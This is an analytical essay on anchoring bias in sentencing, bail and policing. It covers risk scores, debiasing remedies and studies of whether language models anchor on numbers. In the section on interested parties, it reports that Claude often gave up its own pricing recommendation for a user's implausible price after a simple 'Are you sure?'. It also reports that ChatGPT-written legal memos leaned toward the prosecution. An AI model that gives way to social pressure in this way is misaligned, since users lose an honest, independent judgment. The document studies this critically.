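In nearly all the experiments about defendants, participants made predictions, but judges' decisions also depend on aims other than prediction. In the Pennsylvania data that Fogliato and colleagues used, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%).

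A score might affect such decisions even if it didn't change the estimate of risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) raise the possibility that seeing a score makes people care more about reducing risk and less about other aims. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a talk on experiments with bail and lending, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw scores.

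An official who detains anyone whose risk seems to be above 40% would release a defendant they put at 35%. An algorithm's score could change that decision by raising the estimate to 42%, or by making the official more cautious, so that they lower the cutoff to 30%. An arbitrary number would probably affect only the estimate. The difference matters because a more accurate score would correct the inflated estimate but could leave the official just as cautious.

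### What happens when people answer first

If a score is an anchor, an obvious remedy is to ask people for their own estimate before they see it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 531 participants to two groups. In one, 260 people saw the score and the profile together. In the other, 271 people made an estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it.

| Estimate | Average distance from the score |
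|---|---|
| Before seeing the score | 18.8 points |
| With the score shown at once | 16.1 points |
| Revised after seeing the score | 13.3 points |

People who gave their own estimate before seeing the score ended up closer to it than people who saw the score first. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the opposite, and so conclude that participants did not anchor. But there was some anchoring by the usual definition, because estimates made with the score in view were 2.7 points closer to it than estimates made without it. The experiment is better evidence that a score can influence people more when they see it second.

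One possible reason is that people notice a score more when it contradicts a number they have just written down. Participants who answered first said they had revised their risk estimates in 59% of cases, compared with 36% among the others. People asked to answer again may also assume that a different answer is expected. The order had no effect on accuracy, which was about 57.5% in both groups.

In Green and Chen's larger experiment, participants predicted slightly better when they answered before seeing the tool's score. The experiment compared several ways of presenting a score in bail cases and in loan applications, with 732 people in the loan part. Participants who were simply shown the score closed 46% of the gap between unaided people's accuracy and the tool's in bail cases, and 68% in loan cases. Those who answered first closed 60% and 82%. These differences are very small, with effect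 sizes (d) of only 0.03 and 0.05. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's 40 predictions as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Answering first also reduced the racial gap. When participants saw the score before giving their own answer, they adjusted it toward higher risk for black defendants relative to white ones by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they answered first.

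However, the tool had still influenced the first answers. They were more accurate than those of people who never saw any scores, apparently because participants had learned from the scores in earlier cases. A judge who uses a tool every day would have even more opportunity to learn its patterns, good and bad. Professionals may also stick to a first answer more than online workers do, as some of the retired Dutch officers did when they chose a patrol area before seeing an AI's choice.

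In *Anchored in a Data Storm*, Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2018) had students use a visual program to judge whether news accounts on Twitter spread misinformation. In the first of two rounds, 47 students were randomly divided into three groups. Two groups received written tips and training videos that introduced the same two displays in opposite orders, and the third received neither. The order made little difference. Trained students finished in about 26 minutes, compared with 32 for untrained students, and were more confident (82% against 75%), but they were no more accurate. Training officers on one recommended way to read a crime map could likewise make them faster and more confident but no more accurate.

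### Scores, labels, recommendations and drafts

The form of the output seems to matter as much as the order. The first three results in the table show what share of the distance to the score people moved, and the last two show how much disagreement fell.

| Experiment | Output | Answer | Own answer first? | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and Waldo's second | Score out of ten | Score out of ten | No | 0.57 |
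| Green and Chen's first | Percentage | Percentage | No | 0.61 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | Percentage | Yes | 0.37 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | Yes or no | Yes | 10% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | 20% |

When a single experiment varied the order, the algorithm's output pulled people more if they answered before seeing it. The first three rows could be read as showing the opposite, but they come from different tools and measures.

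A clearer pattern is that output has more effect when it takes the same form as the answer. When people gave yes-or-no answers, a yes-or-no prediction removed about twice the share of disagreements that a prediction given as a percentage did. Fogliato and colleagues also think their participants might have changed more predictions if they had seen the tool's yes-or-no prediction. Releases rose after Kentucky added a recommendation to its risk levels, which is consistent with this pattern, though the form of the advice was probably not the only reason.

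An algorithm's influence also depends on whether people can adjust their answers partway. Most people compromise between their own number and the algorithm's, but they can only accept or reject a verdict. Many will therefore keep their first answer, but if the tool is wrong, those who switch will adopt its full error.

An AI-written police report or case summary takes the same form as the document the officer or judge would otherwise write, so a draft could have a strong influence if the pattern holds for text. The draft is also a default, because whatever the officer doesn't change stays in. In Green and Chen's experiment, pre-filling a form with the tool's score made no reliable difference to accuracy, but participants had only one number to check. A report may contain dozens of statements, and a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one because nothing on the page contradicts the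 officer's memory.

Researchers could measure how much an AI draft influences police reports by showing officers the same video of an incident. One group would edit an AI draft that contains a planted error and omits an important fact, a second would write their own account before seeing the draft, and a third would write a report without it. Researchers would then compare each of the first two groups with the third on how often their final reports contained the error or left out the fact.

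## Do prompts to consider alternatives weaken the effect?

If a score or a draft sways officials too much, the easiest response is to prompt them before they decide. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates such attempts with smaller anchoring effects. But the attempts range from a one-line warning to a written list of reasons, so their average effect is little help to an agency choosing among them. Bystranowski and colleagues see signs that debiasing also works in legal decisions, but in a passage that Palo Alto University quotes, they add that the data are too scarce to base policy on.

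People often lump together six remedies that ask quite different things of an official:

| Remedy | What it could mean for a judge with a risk score |
|---|---|
| Warning | Hearing that scores tend to influence people's estimates |
| Instruction to disregard | Having to ignore a score that somebody calculated from the wrong record |
| Consider-the-opposite | Listing reasons why this score may be wrong for this defendant |
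| Counter-anchor | Seeing a second figure on the other side of the judge's own estimate |
| Comparison cases | Seeing what happened in several earlier cases |
| More time, or an own estimate first | Waiting before deciding, or writing down an estimate before the score appears |

Several of these remedies come from theories of anchoring. Asking people to consider the opposite follows from selective accessibility, showing them comparison cases from scale distortion, and giving them extra time from insufficient adjustment. A remedy can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, so each one needs its own test.

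### Warnings

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which warning people about the anchoring effect did not reduce it, even when the warning included the direction in which the anchor would push their answers. Offering a prize for the best estimate didn't help either. Rachlinski and colleagues also report that merely warning people does little.

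One likely reason is that a warning doesn't tell people how far to correct. Suppose a judge sees a score of 70%, knows that it may have pulled her estimate upward, and arrives at 52%. She can't tell whether she would have said 30% or 50% without the score. She may also believe that the score didn't affect her, as most of the lawyers who threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand believed about the dice, and then she would see no reason to correct her estimate.

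Some warnings concern the tool rather than its user. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires courts to attach to risk scores. They gave 50 past cases to 878 Americans with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Plainer wording and information about the tool's low accuracy made little difference.

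As with the scores in the Pennsylvania experiment, people's decisions changed little even when their estimates did. An agency that checks only whether officers say they trust the tool less could therefore wrongly conclude that its warning had worked.

### Telling people to ignore a number

Courts rely heavily on the idea that people can disregard something they have heard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested this idea on judges in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* In one experiment, some of the judges learned what a party had demanded during a settlement conference and had difficulty disregarding it, though they were not supposed to use it in deciding the case.

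Bystranowski and colleagues report two comparisons with judges who had heard no demand, and found effects of d = 0.58 among 100 judges and d = 0.86 among 75. The average for all legal studies with a control group is also 0.58, so the rule against using the demand doesn't seem to have made it weaker than an ordinary legal anchor. But neither comparison included judges who were free to use the demand, so the rule may have weakened an effect that would otherwise have been larger.

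Research on juries suggests the same, though it mostly concerns evidence of guilt instead of numbers. A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, covering 48 studies and 8,474 participants, found that inadmissible evidence had a small but reliable effect on verdicts even after a judge told jurors to ignore it. Stetson University (2025) quotes the meta-analysis's finding that, for evidence favouring the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said only that the police had obtained the evidence illegally. Proposed explanations include that people resist being told what not to do and that they don't understand the instruction.

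A judge who hears that a score belongs to a different man with the same name has a good reason to discard it and may do better than these jurors, but nobody seems to have tested that case.

An experiment by Stein and Drouin (2018), in *Cognitive Bias in the Courtroom*, appears much more encouraging. It had three versions, which Bystranowski and colleagues label "ignore", "identify" and "counter". They list these effect sizes (d), which measure distance without showing its direction:

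| Version | Low anchor against none | High anchor against none | High anchor against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Identify | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Counter | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The last column suggests that ignoring a number or pointing it out works well, while countering it doesn't. But the labels could describe what an opposing lawyer did about the number instead of what jurors had to do. The article's subtitle includes the phrase "tactical debiasing", which sounds like advice to lawyers. If it was the lawyer who ignored the number, the "ignore" version didn't test a remedy.

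There is also no high-low comparison without any of the three responses, so these figures don't show how much any of them reduced the effect. The difference between 0.76 and the two smaller values is borderline, since chance alone would produce one that large in about 5–8% of such experiments.

The other columns give another reason for doubt. If a low number lowers awards and a high number raises them, the low-anchor and high-anchor groups should differ more from each other than either does from the control group, which saw no number. That is true of the "counter" version. In the other two versions, the low-anchor group was closer to the high-anchor group than to the control group, so both numbers seem to have shifted awards in the same direction. A small gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups therefore doesn't establish that people disregarded the numbers.

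### Reasons why the number may be wrong

The best-known test of the consider-the-opposite strategy took place in garages. An experimenter working with Mussweiler and colleagues drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a small dent was still worth repairing. He spoke to 60 men, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, most with more than ten years in the trade. They could inspect the car and knew its age and mileage.

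The experimenter mentioned to some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to others that it should sell for about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500, so each figure was 500 marks outside the reasonable range. Half the experts had to give reasons why the experimenter's figure might be wrong before they estimated the car's value, and this reduced the anchor's effect.

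The experts may have stayed close to the customer's figure out of politeness. A mechanic who hopes for a repair job won't want to tell a customer that his car is worth half what he thinks, and a request for objections gives the mechanic permission to be frank. Mussweiler and colleagues saw this problem and planned to check whether the prompt worked better when people produced more arguments, which politeness alone wouldn't explain. They attribute the reduction to the arguments themselves. A police officer may feel similar social pressure when a supervisor has just presented the department's new tool. Asking for objections could then help by relieving that pressure or by making the officer think of counterarguments.

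The study had about 15 people in each of its four groups, too few to show whether the prompt removed a quarter of the anchor's effect or nearly all of it. An effect size from two groups of 15 has a margin of error of about 0.7, and the difference between two such effect sizes has a margin of about 1.0.

Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson on the chance that a Republican would win the next US presidential election. Participants first said whether the chance was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number. The digits significantly affected the estimates of people who then listed no reasons or a reason that fitted the number, but not those of people who listed a reason against it. The direction of the reasoning therefore seems to matter. Someone who sees a high risk score and thinks hard about why the defendant might be dangerous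 may be no less anchored.

In both experiments, the researchers prompted people at the right moment and told them what to argue against. Following such a prompt is easier than remembering a general rule from a training course and applying it during a busy shift. A form could include a similar prompt beside each score, with space to write one fact that makes the score too high or too low for this person.

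In the second laboratory study by Mussweiler and colleagues, the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive. This suggests that listing reasons against an anchor adds a separate pull in the other direction while leaving the anchoring in place, so it could correct too little or too much. If a prosecutor's demand adds eight months to a judge's sentence and listing reasons against it takes off five, the sentence is still three months too high. If the demand adds only three months to another judge's sentence, the same list would leave it two months too low.

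The prompt could also push people away from a number they should take into account. All the anchors in these experiments were arbitrary or deliberately wrong, so moving away from them was an improvement by design. But a prompt that asks only for reasons against a good risk score may make judges less accurate. Asking for reasons on both sides would be more balanced, but it might also weaken the correction.

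### A second number

A defence lawyer can easily provide a counter-anchor by naming a lower sum, and an agency can do so by displaying a second tool's score. Pooled results from legal studies are mixed on whether this works. In studies with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found a smaller anchoring effect with a counter-anchor (d = 0.40) than without one (d = 0.63). In comparisons of high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (d = 1.18) than without one (d = 0.84), but that difference could easily be due to chance. These averages come from different experiments with different cases and sums, so the counter-anchor may not have caused either difference.

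Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, compared three defence responses to a plaintiff's demand in one randomised experiment. Mock jurors saw a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff demanded $250,000 or $5 million. The defence proposed $50,000, attacked the demand or said nothing about it. Many defence lawyers avoid naming a sum because they fear that jurors will take it as an admission of liability, but Campbell and colleagues found no sign that jurors did.

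But the plaintiff's number still had a strong effect. Bystranowski and colleagues list two comparisons of high and low demands from this experiment, with effect sizes of 1.71 and 1.19, both well above the average for legal studies.

Arithmetic limits how much a low counter-anchor can offset a high demand. Suppose a judge would give 24 months without hearing any proposal, and each proposal moves the sentence by 30% of the difference between it and 24 months. A demand for 60 months adds 10.8 months. A defence proposal of 12 months subtracts 3.6, leaving a sentence of about 31 months. Even a proposal of no prison would subtract only 7.2. To cancel the demand, the defence would have to propose minus 12 months. Sentences and awards cannot go below zero but often have no nearby upper limit, which favours whoever wants the higher number.

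Two numbers that are far apart can also make decisions less consistent, as they did among the law students who read opposing sentencing demands.

### Three awards from other cases

Rachlinski and colleagues tested comparison cases on 242 judges, who averaged 14 years' experience, at a conference in Ohio. They suspected that anchors distort judges' sense of how an injury translates into dollars, and hoped that a few real awards would give the judges a more reliable scale.

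The judges read about a 31-year-old schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit his car. The defendant had admitted liability, so the judges had to decide only the award for pain and suffering. In his testimony, the teacher mentioned a court television show in which "a victim like me" had won money. One third of the judges read that the sum was $150,000, one third that it was $10 million, and the rest read no sum. In every version, the judge had already upheld an objection that the remark was irrelevant.

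Half the judges in each group also read a paragraph about three awards that Ohio's appeals courts had upheld. A plaintiff who lost a thumb got $214,000, one with crippling back pain and an amputated leg got $1.05 million, and a young man left quadriplegic with severe brain damage got $11 million. The table gives the median awards of the 226 judges who named a sum.

| Sum on the television show | Without comparison awards | With comparison awards |
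|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| None | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low anchor reduced the median by $250,000 with or without the comparison awards. The high anchor raised it by the same amount without them but had no effect with them.

Judges who saw the $10 million figure gave a median award of $1 million with or without the comparison cases. The cases closed the gap by raising the awards of judges who had seen no sum, so they failed if the aim was to bring anchored judges back to the $750,000 that their colleagues would have awarded unaided.

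It isn't clear that the high anchor had an effect for the comparison awards to remove. A few judges gave very large awards, so Rachlinski and colleagues also analysed the square roots of the awards, which reduces the influence of outliers. The high anchor had no reliable effect in that analysis or in a third that used only the ranking of the awards. The low anchor's effect was more robust, and the comparison awards didn't reduce it in either of the two analyses that tested this.

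The comparison awards were probably anchors themselves. The median of $1 million is very close to the $1.05 million awarded to the plaintiff with the amputated leg, whose injury was most like the teacher's. Relying on that award may have been sensible. If judges learned from the awards what appeal courts in their state accept, then $750,000 was too low and the extra information improved the result. There is no way to check this, because the case has no true value.

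Seeing the real awards from three comparison cases did little to make the judges agree with each other more, although it shifted the median by a third. Among judges who saw no television award, the middle half gave between $325,000 and $1.25 million without the comparison cases, and between $750,000 and $2.5 million with them. The top of that range was 3.8 times the bottom without the cases and 3.3 times the bottom with them.

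Bystranowski and colleagues are more hopeful about this remedy. They found somewhat smaller effects when a case contained several other numbers (d = 0.66, compared with 0.84 for a single anchor), though from only two comparisons. They suggest giving courts the average award for a type of case. An average has an advantage over three hand-picked cases, because whoever picks the cases influences the answer. The Ohio awards happened to run up to $11 million, and three awards below $500,000 might well have lowered the median.

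The study also shows that ruling a number irrelevant does little to weaken its effect. In the scenario, all of these judges had ruled the $150,000 figure irrelevant, but it still cut the median award by a third. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that, unless somebody finds a better remedy, courts must keep such numbers away from judges, supply meaningful ones or limit judges' discretion. Some courts already bar lawyers from naming figures. A police department can't withhold a score from the officers it bought the tool for, but it can control when they see it.

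### More time, and a pause before the advice

Röseler and colleagues found that time limits made almost no difference to ordinary estimates, but the online workers tested by Rastogi and colleagues rejected more of an AI's wrong predictions when they had more time to decide.

Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Someone who doesn't know the length of a river gains little from another minute's thought, but the workers had ten facts about each student in front of them and could use the extra seconds to read them. If this explanation is right, extra time helps officials only when they have information to check.

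Collins doubts the result is reliable. Rastogi and colleagues report a single statistical test of the pattern, which seems barely to reach significance, and they didn't register their analysis in advance. Disagreement with the AI is also an ambiguous measure, because a worker may start from the AI's answer and adjust, as in anchoring, or may simply follow the AI unless something in the file looks wrong.

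In the second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave some workers a constant 18 seconds per case and others 10 or 25 seconds, chosen either at random or according to the AI's confidence. Collins concluded from the results that whatever made workers less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Any remedy for reliance on a tool can run into this problem. Suppose that the tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right in a share a of cases. A prompt makes people reject its wrong answers more often by g percentage points, and its right answers more often by l points. Accuracy rises only if

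$$(1-a)\,g > a\,l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{g}{l} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a tool is right 60% of the time, a prompt to consider alternatives must raise the rejection rate for wrong answers by at least 1.5 percentage points for every point it adds to the rejection rate for right answers, or decisions will get worse overall. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the required increase is about 5.7 points. A prompt that makes officers generally more sceptical could therefore improve decisions made with a poor tool and worsen those made with a good one. Most anchoring experiments can't detect this harm because they test only numbers that people ought to ignore.

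Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. One made them wait for the suggestion, one showed it only if they asked, and one had them decide before seeing it and then let them revise. In an experiment on nutrition with 199 people, participants relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when they were shown the AI's answer with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so an agency can't assume that these designs will help the officers who need them most.

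Deciding before seeing a risk score improved people's accuracy little or not at all, and in the Pennsylvania experiment it left them closer to the score. Its main value to an agency may be that it records what officers thought before they saw the score, so the agency can measure how far the tool moves them.

### What the officers in Milwaukee were asked to do

In the Milwaukee crime-mapping study, seven police participants kept the default map. Haque and colleagues mention that they urged an agent to change the settings and make another map, but the agent declined. This can look like evidence that prompts fail, since a gentler prompt might seem even less likely to work than a direct request.

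But trying other settings is different from considering the opposite. A person could produce all 48 maps without thinking of a reason why any of them was wrong. Considering the opposite means looking for faults in the first map, which doesn't require changing the settings. Some agents came close to this when they questioned the crime data, but nobody asked them to apply those doubts to a particular hotspot, as a consider-the-opposite prompt would.

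The request to change settings wasn't a controlled test either. Haque and colleagues quote one agent's reply, and no group of officers worked without such encouragement. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a prompt would help officers.

A proper test would show officers a map with a known fault, such as a hotspot that exists only because a clerk entered the same burglaries twice. Before placing their patrols, half the officers, chosen at random, would write down one reason why each hotspot might be misleading. The other half would describe each hotspot in writing, which takes as long but doesn't require objections. A useful prompt would lead officers to drop the false hotspot and keep the real ones. If they also moved patrols away from the real ones, the prompt would only have made them distrust the map.

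Testing whether a prompt weakens anchoring would take a much larger study than any described here. To have an 80% chance of showing that a prompt halves an anchoring effect of d = 0.62, researchers would need about 1,300 people, divided among high and low anchors with and without the prompt. The garage study had 60 people and the Ohio study had 242. Few police departments could spare 1,300 officers, but having each officer judge a dozen maps would greatly reduce the number needed.

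## Do language models anchor too?

A judge who has heard a prosecutor's demand can't unhear it, and most of the remedies tried on people correct for it only partly. A court could instead get its first opinion from a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. But if the case file contains the demand, the demand may shift the model's suggestion as well. (For a model, anchoring means only that the output shifts toward a number, whatever happens inside the program.)

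Language models may be less easily biased than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. A model that resists sympathy may still be swayed by a number, so anchoring has to be tested separately.

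### A dice total before a shoplifting case

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the German dice study for Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. In September and October 2026, they gave Jev 1.13.0 the same shoplifting case thousands of times. They put one irrelevant statement before the case, giving the total of two dice, from 2 to 12. Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. For each total, the researchers collected 500 responses and calculated the average sentence implied by Jev's probabilities.

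That average was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. People in the human study gave 5.28 and 7.81 months after the same two numbers. The anchoring indices are

$$\text{Jev: } \frac{6.55-6.25}{9-3} = 0.05 \qquad\qquad \text{people: } \frac{7.81-5.28}{9-3} \approx 0.42$$

Jev's implied sentence therefore shifted about an eighth as much as people's sentences did. It rose by 0.47 months between the lowest total, 2, and the highest, 12.

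The effect size d would give the opposite impression. The published confidence interval implies that Jev's responses to the same prompt had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 months, which makes d roughly 4, compared with 0.80 for people. Jev's d is large because the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the index is better for comparing a model with people.

Even the index may understate how susceptible Jev is to anchoring compared with people. In the human study, the dice determined a prosecutor's demand in months, while Jev was told only that somebody had thrown two dice. People's answers might also have shifted less after such a stray remark.

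Jev's average confidence was also low, never exceeding 17.6% and falling to 0.8% after a total of 12. On this measure, a confidence near zero means that the probabilities are spread almost evenly across the sentences on the scale. A perfectly even spread would give an average of six months, so an average of 6.25 may reflect the scale more than any judgment about shoplifting. Imperatrice and colleagues add that Jev's documentation warns against reading exact values from such scores.

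The implied sentence fell as the dice total rose from 2 to 4, and generally increased only from 5 onward. The 500 responses per total make these averages precise for this one prompt, but another case or wording could give a different result.

### Facts a model has learned, and quantities it hasn't

Other 2026 tests suggest that the effect depends heavily on what the model has to estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 50 factual questions. Each prompt contained a number 1.5 times too high or too low, and attributed it either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. Random numbers had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The small open model Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely.

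These results don't prove that the stronger models resist anchors in general. Jhang points out that a model that already has the right answer can reasonably ignore any other number. Preliminary screening flagged this problem for GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about both real and invented quantities. The anchor had no effect on the model's answers about real quantities but almost entirely determined its answers about invented ones.

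| Test | Model | What it estimated | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Jev 1.13.0 | A sentence for shoplifting | 0.05 |
| Jhang | gpt-oss-120b | Facts | 0.04 |
| Jhang | Qwen3-8B | Facts | 0.95 |
| Bose | gpt-oss-120b | Facts | 0 |
| Bose | gpt-oss-120b | Invented quantities | Close to 1 |

(Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so the values are only roughly comparable.)

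Bose notes that following the anchor may be rational for an invented quantity, because the prompt contains no other clue to the answer. A criminal sentence falls somewhere between an invented quantity and a factual question. A model has presumably learned from its training text what courts usually give for burglary, but there may be no right number of months for a particular burglar. A good score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that an anchor wouldn't affect the sentence a model suggests.

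Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, examined why some questions are more vulnerable to anchoring than others. They asked six Llama and Qwen models with about seven or eight billion parameters each questions such as how old Gandhi was when he died. Some prompts began by saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. The researchers measured how far the number shifted the probabilities each model gave to nine possible answers. The shift was smaller when the model had strongly favoured one answer beforehand, whether or not that answer was right. High numbers also shifted the probabilities more than low ones.

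If this holds for sentencing, anchors would matter most in unusual cases, where a judge would most want a second opinion. A prosecutor's high figure would also have more influence than a defence lawyer's low one. But these are small models answering trivia questions, and Jev's answers barely moved despite its very low confidence.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce anchoring in language models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared 11 models and found weaker anchoring in larger ones and in those that reason at length before answering. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning in seven models and found that increasing it did not reduce anchoring. The two results are compatible if reasoning models anchor less for some other reason, such as having learned more facts.

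In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced the anchoring effect on all five questions, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

### When the number comes from somebody with a reason

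A prosecutor's demand resembles advice more than a dice total. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better for a person facing an everyday decision. Labelling one option as the current arrangement, and saying that the label was random, generally made much less difference than a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances, which had a large effect. A model that ignores dice may therefore still follow a prosecutor's demand. It should give the demand some weight because the prosecutor knows the case, but only up to a point, because the prosecutor also represents one side.

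The closest tests of how models respond to a number from an interested party come from business. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) examines how Claude and ChatGPT responded when users suggested a price. The timing of the user's challenge had the largest effect. A single follow-up question, "Are you sure?", often led Claude to drop its own recommendation and adopt the user's price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised more cautiously. Removing the demand from the file would therefore protect only the model's first answer, because a clerk could then mention the demand and ask the model to reconsider.

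The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a test of persuasion in which 20 models or set-ups judged between two advocates. The stronger advocate had a statistically significant influence on all of them. Good advocacy also sways human judges, as it should when the argument is better. But if a model's judgment depends on the lawyers' skill, the court isn't getting an opinion independent of theirs.

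### Closer to the average than the judges

The most favourable evidence for models in sentencing is a comparison with 123 retired judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, using several styles of prompt. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were.

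The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and call the judges' average a conservative benchmark. They argue that a model that stays closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct answer. This is partly right. Suppose that the correct sentence is T, the judges' sentences have an average of M and a standard deviation of σ, and the model's have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The average squared errors are

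$$\text{judges: } \sigma^2 + (M-T)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{model: } s^2 + (m-T)^2$$

If the model's average sentence equals the judges' average and its answers vary less, its error is smaller than theirs whatever the correct sentence is. The reduction comes from leaving out the differences between individual judges.

But the argument can fail if the model's average is slightly further from the correct sentence than the judges' average is. Suppose the judges average 60 months with a standard deviation of 20, and the model averages 68 with a standard deviation of 5. The model's typical distance from the judges' average is 9.4 months, less than half of theirs. But if the correct sentence is 30 months, the judges' typical error is 36.1 months and the model's is 38.3. The model also does worse than the judge who gave 35 months, although that judge is 25 months from the average and would look like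 one of the least reliable in the study.

The judges' average may be wrong for reasons they all share. If everyone who sentences a type of crime has spent years hearing high sentencing demands, those demands will have raised the average, and a model that matches it will reproduce that effect. Closeness to the average does show that a model follows normal practice, which is useful if the aim is to treat similar defendants alike.

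### One suggestion for every judge

A model that gives every judge the same suggestion can, like a shared risk score, make sentences more consistent and still shift their average in the wrong direction. Suppose judges are right on average about an offence, the model suggests a sentence six months too long, and each judge moves halfway toward that suggestion. The average sentence becomes three months too long, while the differences between judges halve. A court administrator who looked only at those differences would conclude that sentencing had improved.

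Asking a second model might not expose the error. In a pilot study with real cases, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found that models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', and that runs of one model and different models agreed considerably. Agreement between models is reassuring only if their errors are independent, and models trained on much the same text may make the same errors. Showing the second model the first one's answer would make it even less independent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores have this effect on models that grade other work.

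Language models may lean consistently toward one side. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports on over 140,000 legal memos that a widely used ChatGPT model wrote from real police reports of common low-level offences. The researchers expected to find racial bias, but the more basic problem was what they call a prosecutorial default bias, in which the output favoured the prosecution even without a number from a prosecutor.

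Courts also can't count on models to be consistent in every task. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran each version of an invented employment-discrimination case ten times through several models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking's from $8 million to $35 million. Part of that spread reflects whether the file described the employer as prestigious, but the ranges are far wider than the difference between the average awards with and without that description. A judge who asked a model once would see only one award from such a range and couldn't know how much a second might differ.

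### From the demand to the model to the judge

A demand can reach the sentence through the model in two steps. Assume, purely for illustration, that the model's suggestion has an anchoring index of 0.3 with respect to the demand, and that the judge's sentence has an index of 0.5 with respect to the suggestion. If the prosecutor asks for 34 months instead of 12, the suggestion rises by 0.3 × 22 = 6.6 months, and the sentence by half of that, 3.3 months. The index for the whole chain is the product:

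$$0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

This makes the model look like a filter, since less than a sixth of the change in the demand reaches the sentence. But the product covers only the route through the model, and the judge normally hears the demand as well. Suppose that the demand moves the judge's own view with an index of 0.36, as in the German experiment of 2001, and that the judge then goes halfway from that view to the suggestion. The total is

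$$0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.33$$

The model has barely reduced the demand's influence. If the model's index were 0.05, like Jev's with the dice, the total would be about 0.21. If it were 0.9, the total would be 0.63, much more than if the judge had worked alone. Under these assumptions, a model's suggestion reduces a demand's influence only if the demand moves the model less than it moves the judge.

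The judge might also treat the model's suggestion as independent confirmation of the demand and respond fully to both. The two effects would then total 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51, even though the model alone is less anchored than the judge.

Multiplying averages can also hide that the effect is concentrated in hard cases. Suppose the two indices are 0 and 0.2 in the half of cases where the answer is fairly clear, and 0.6 and 0.8 in the half where it is unclear. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the true average effect through the model is (0 + 0.48)/2 = 0.24 instead of 0.15, and all of it falls on defendants in the unclear cases. Owusu and Feldman's results make this pattern plausible for the model, and a judge who is unsure of the right sentence has more reason to rely on a suggestion.

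## Choosing, testing and supervising a decision aid

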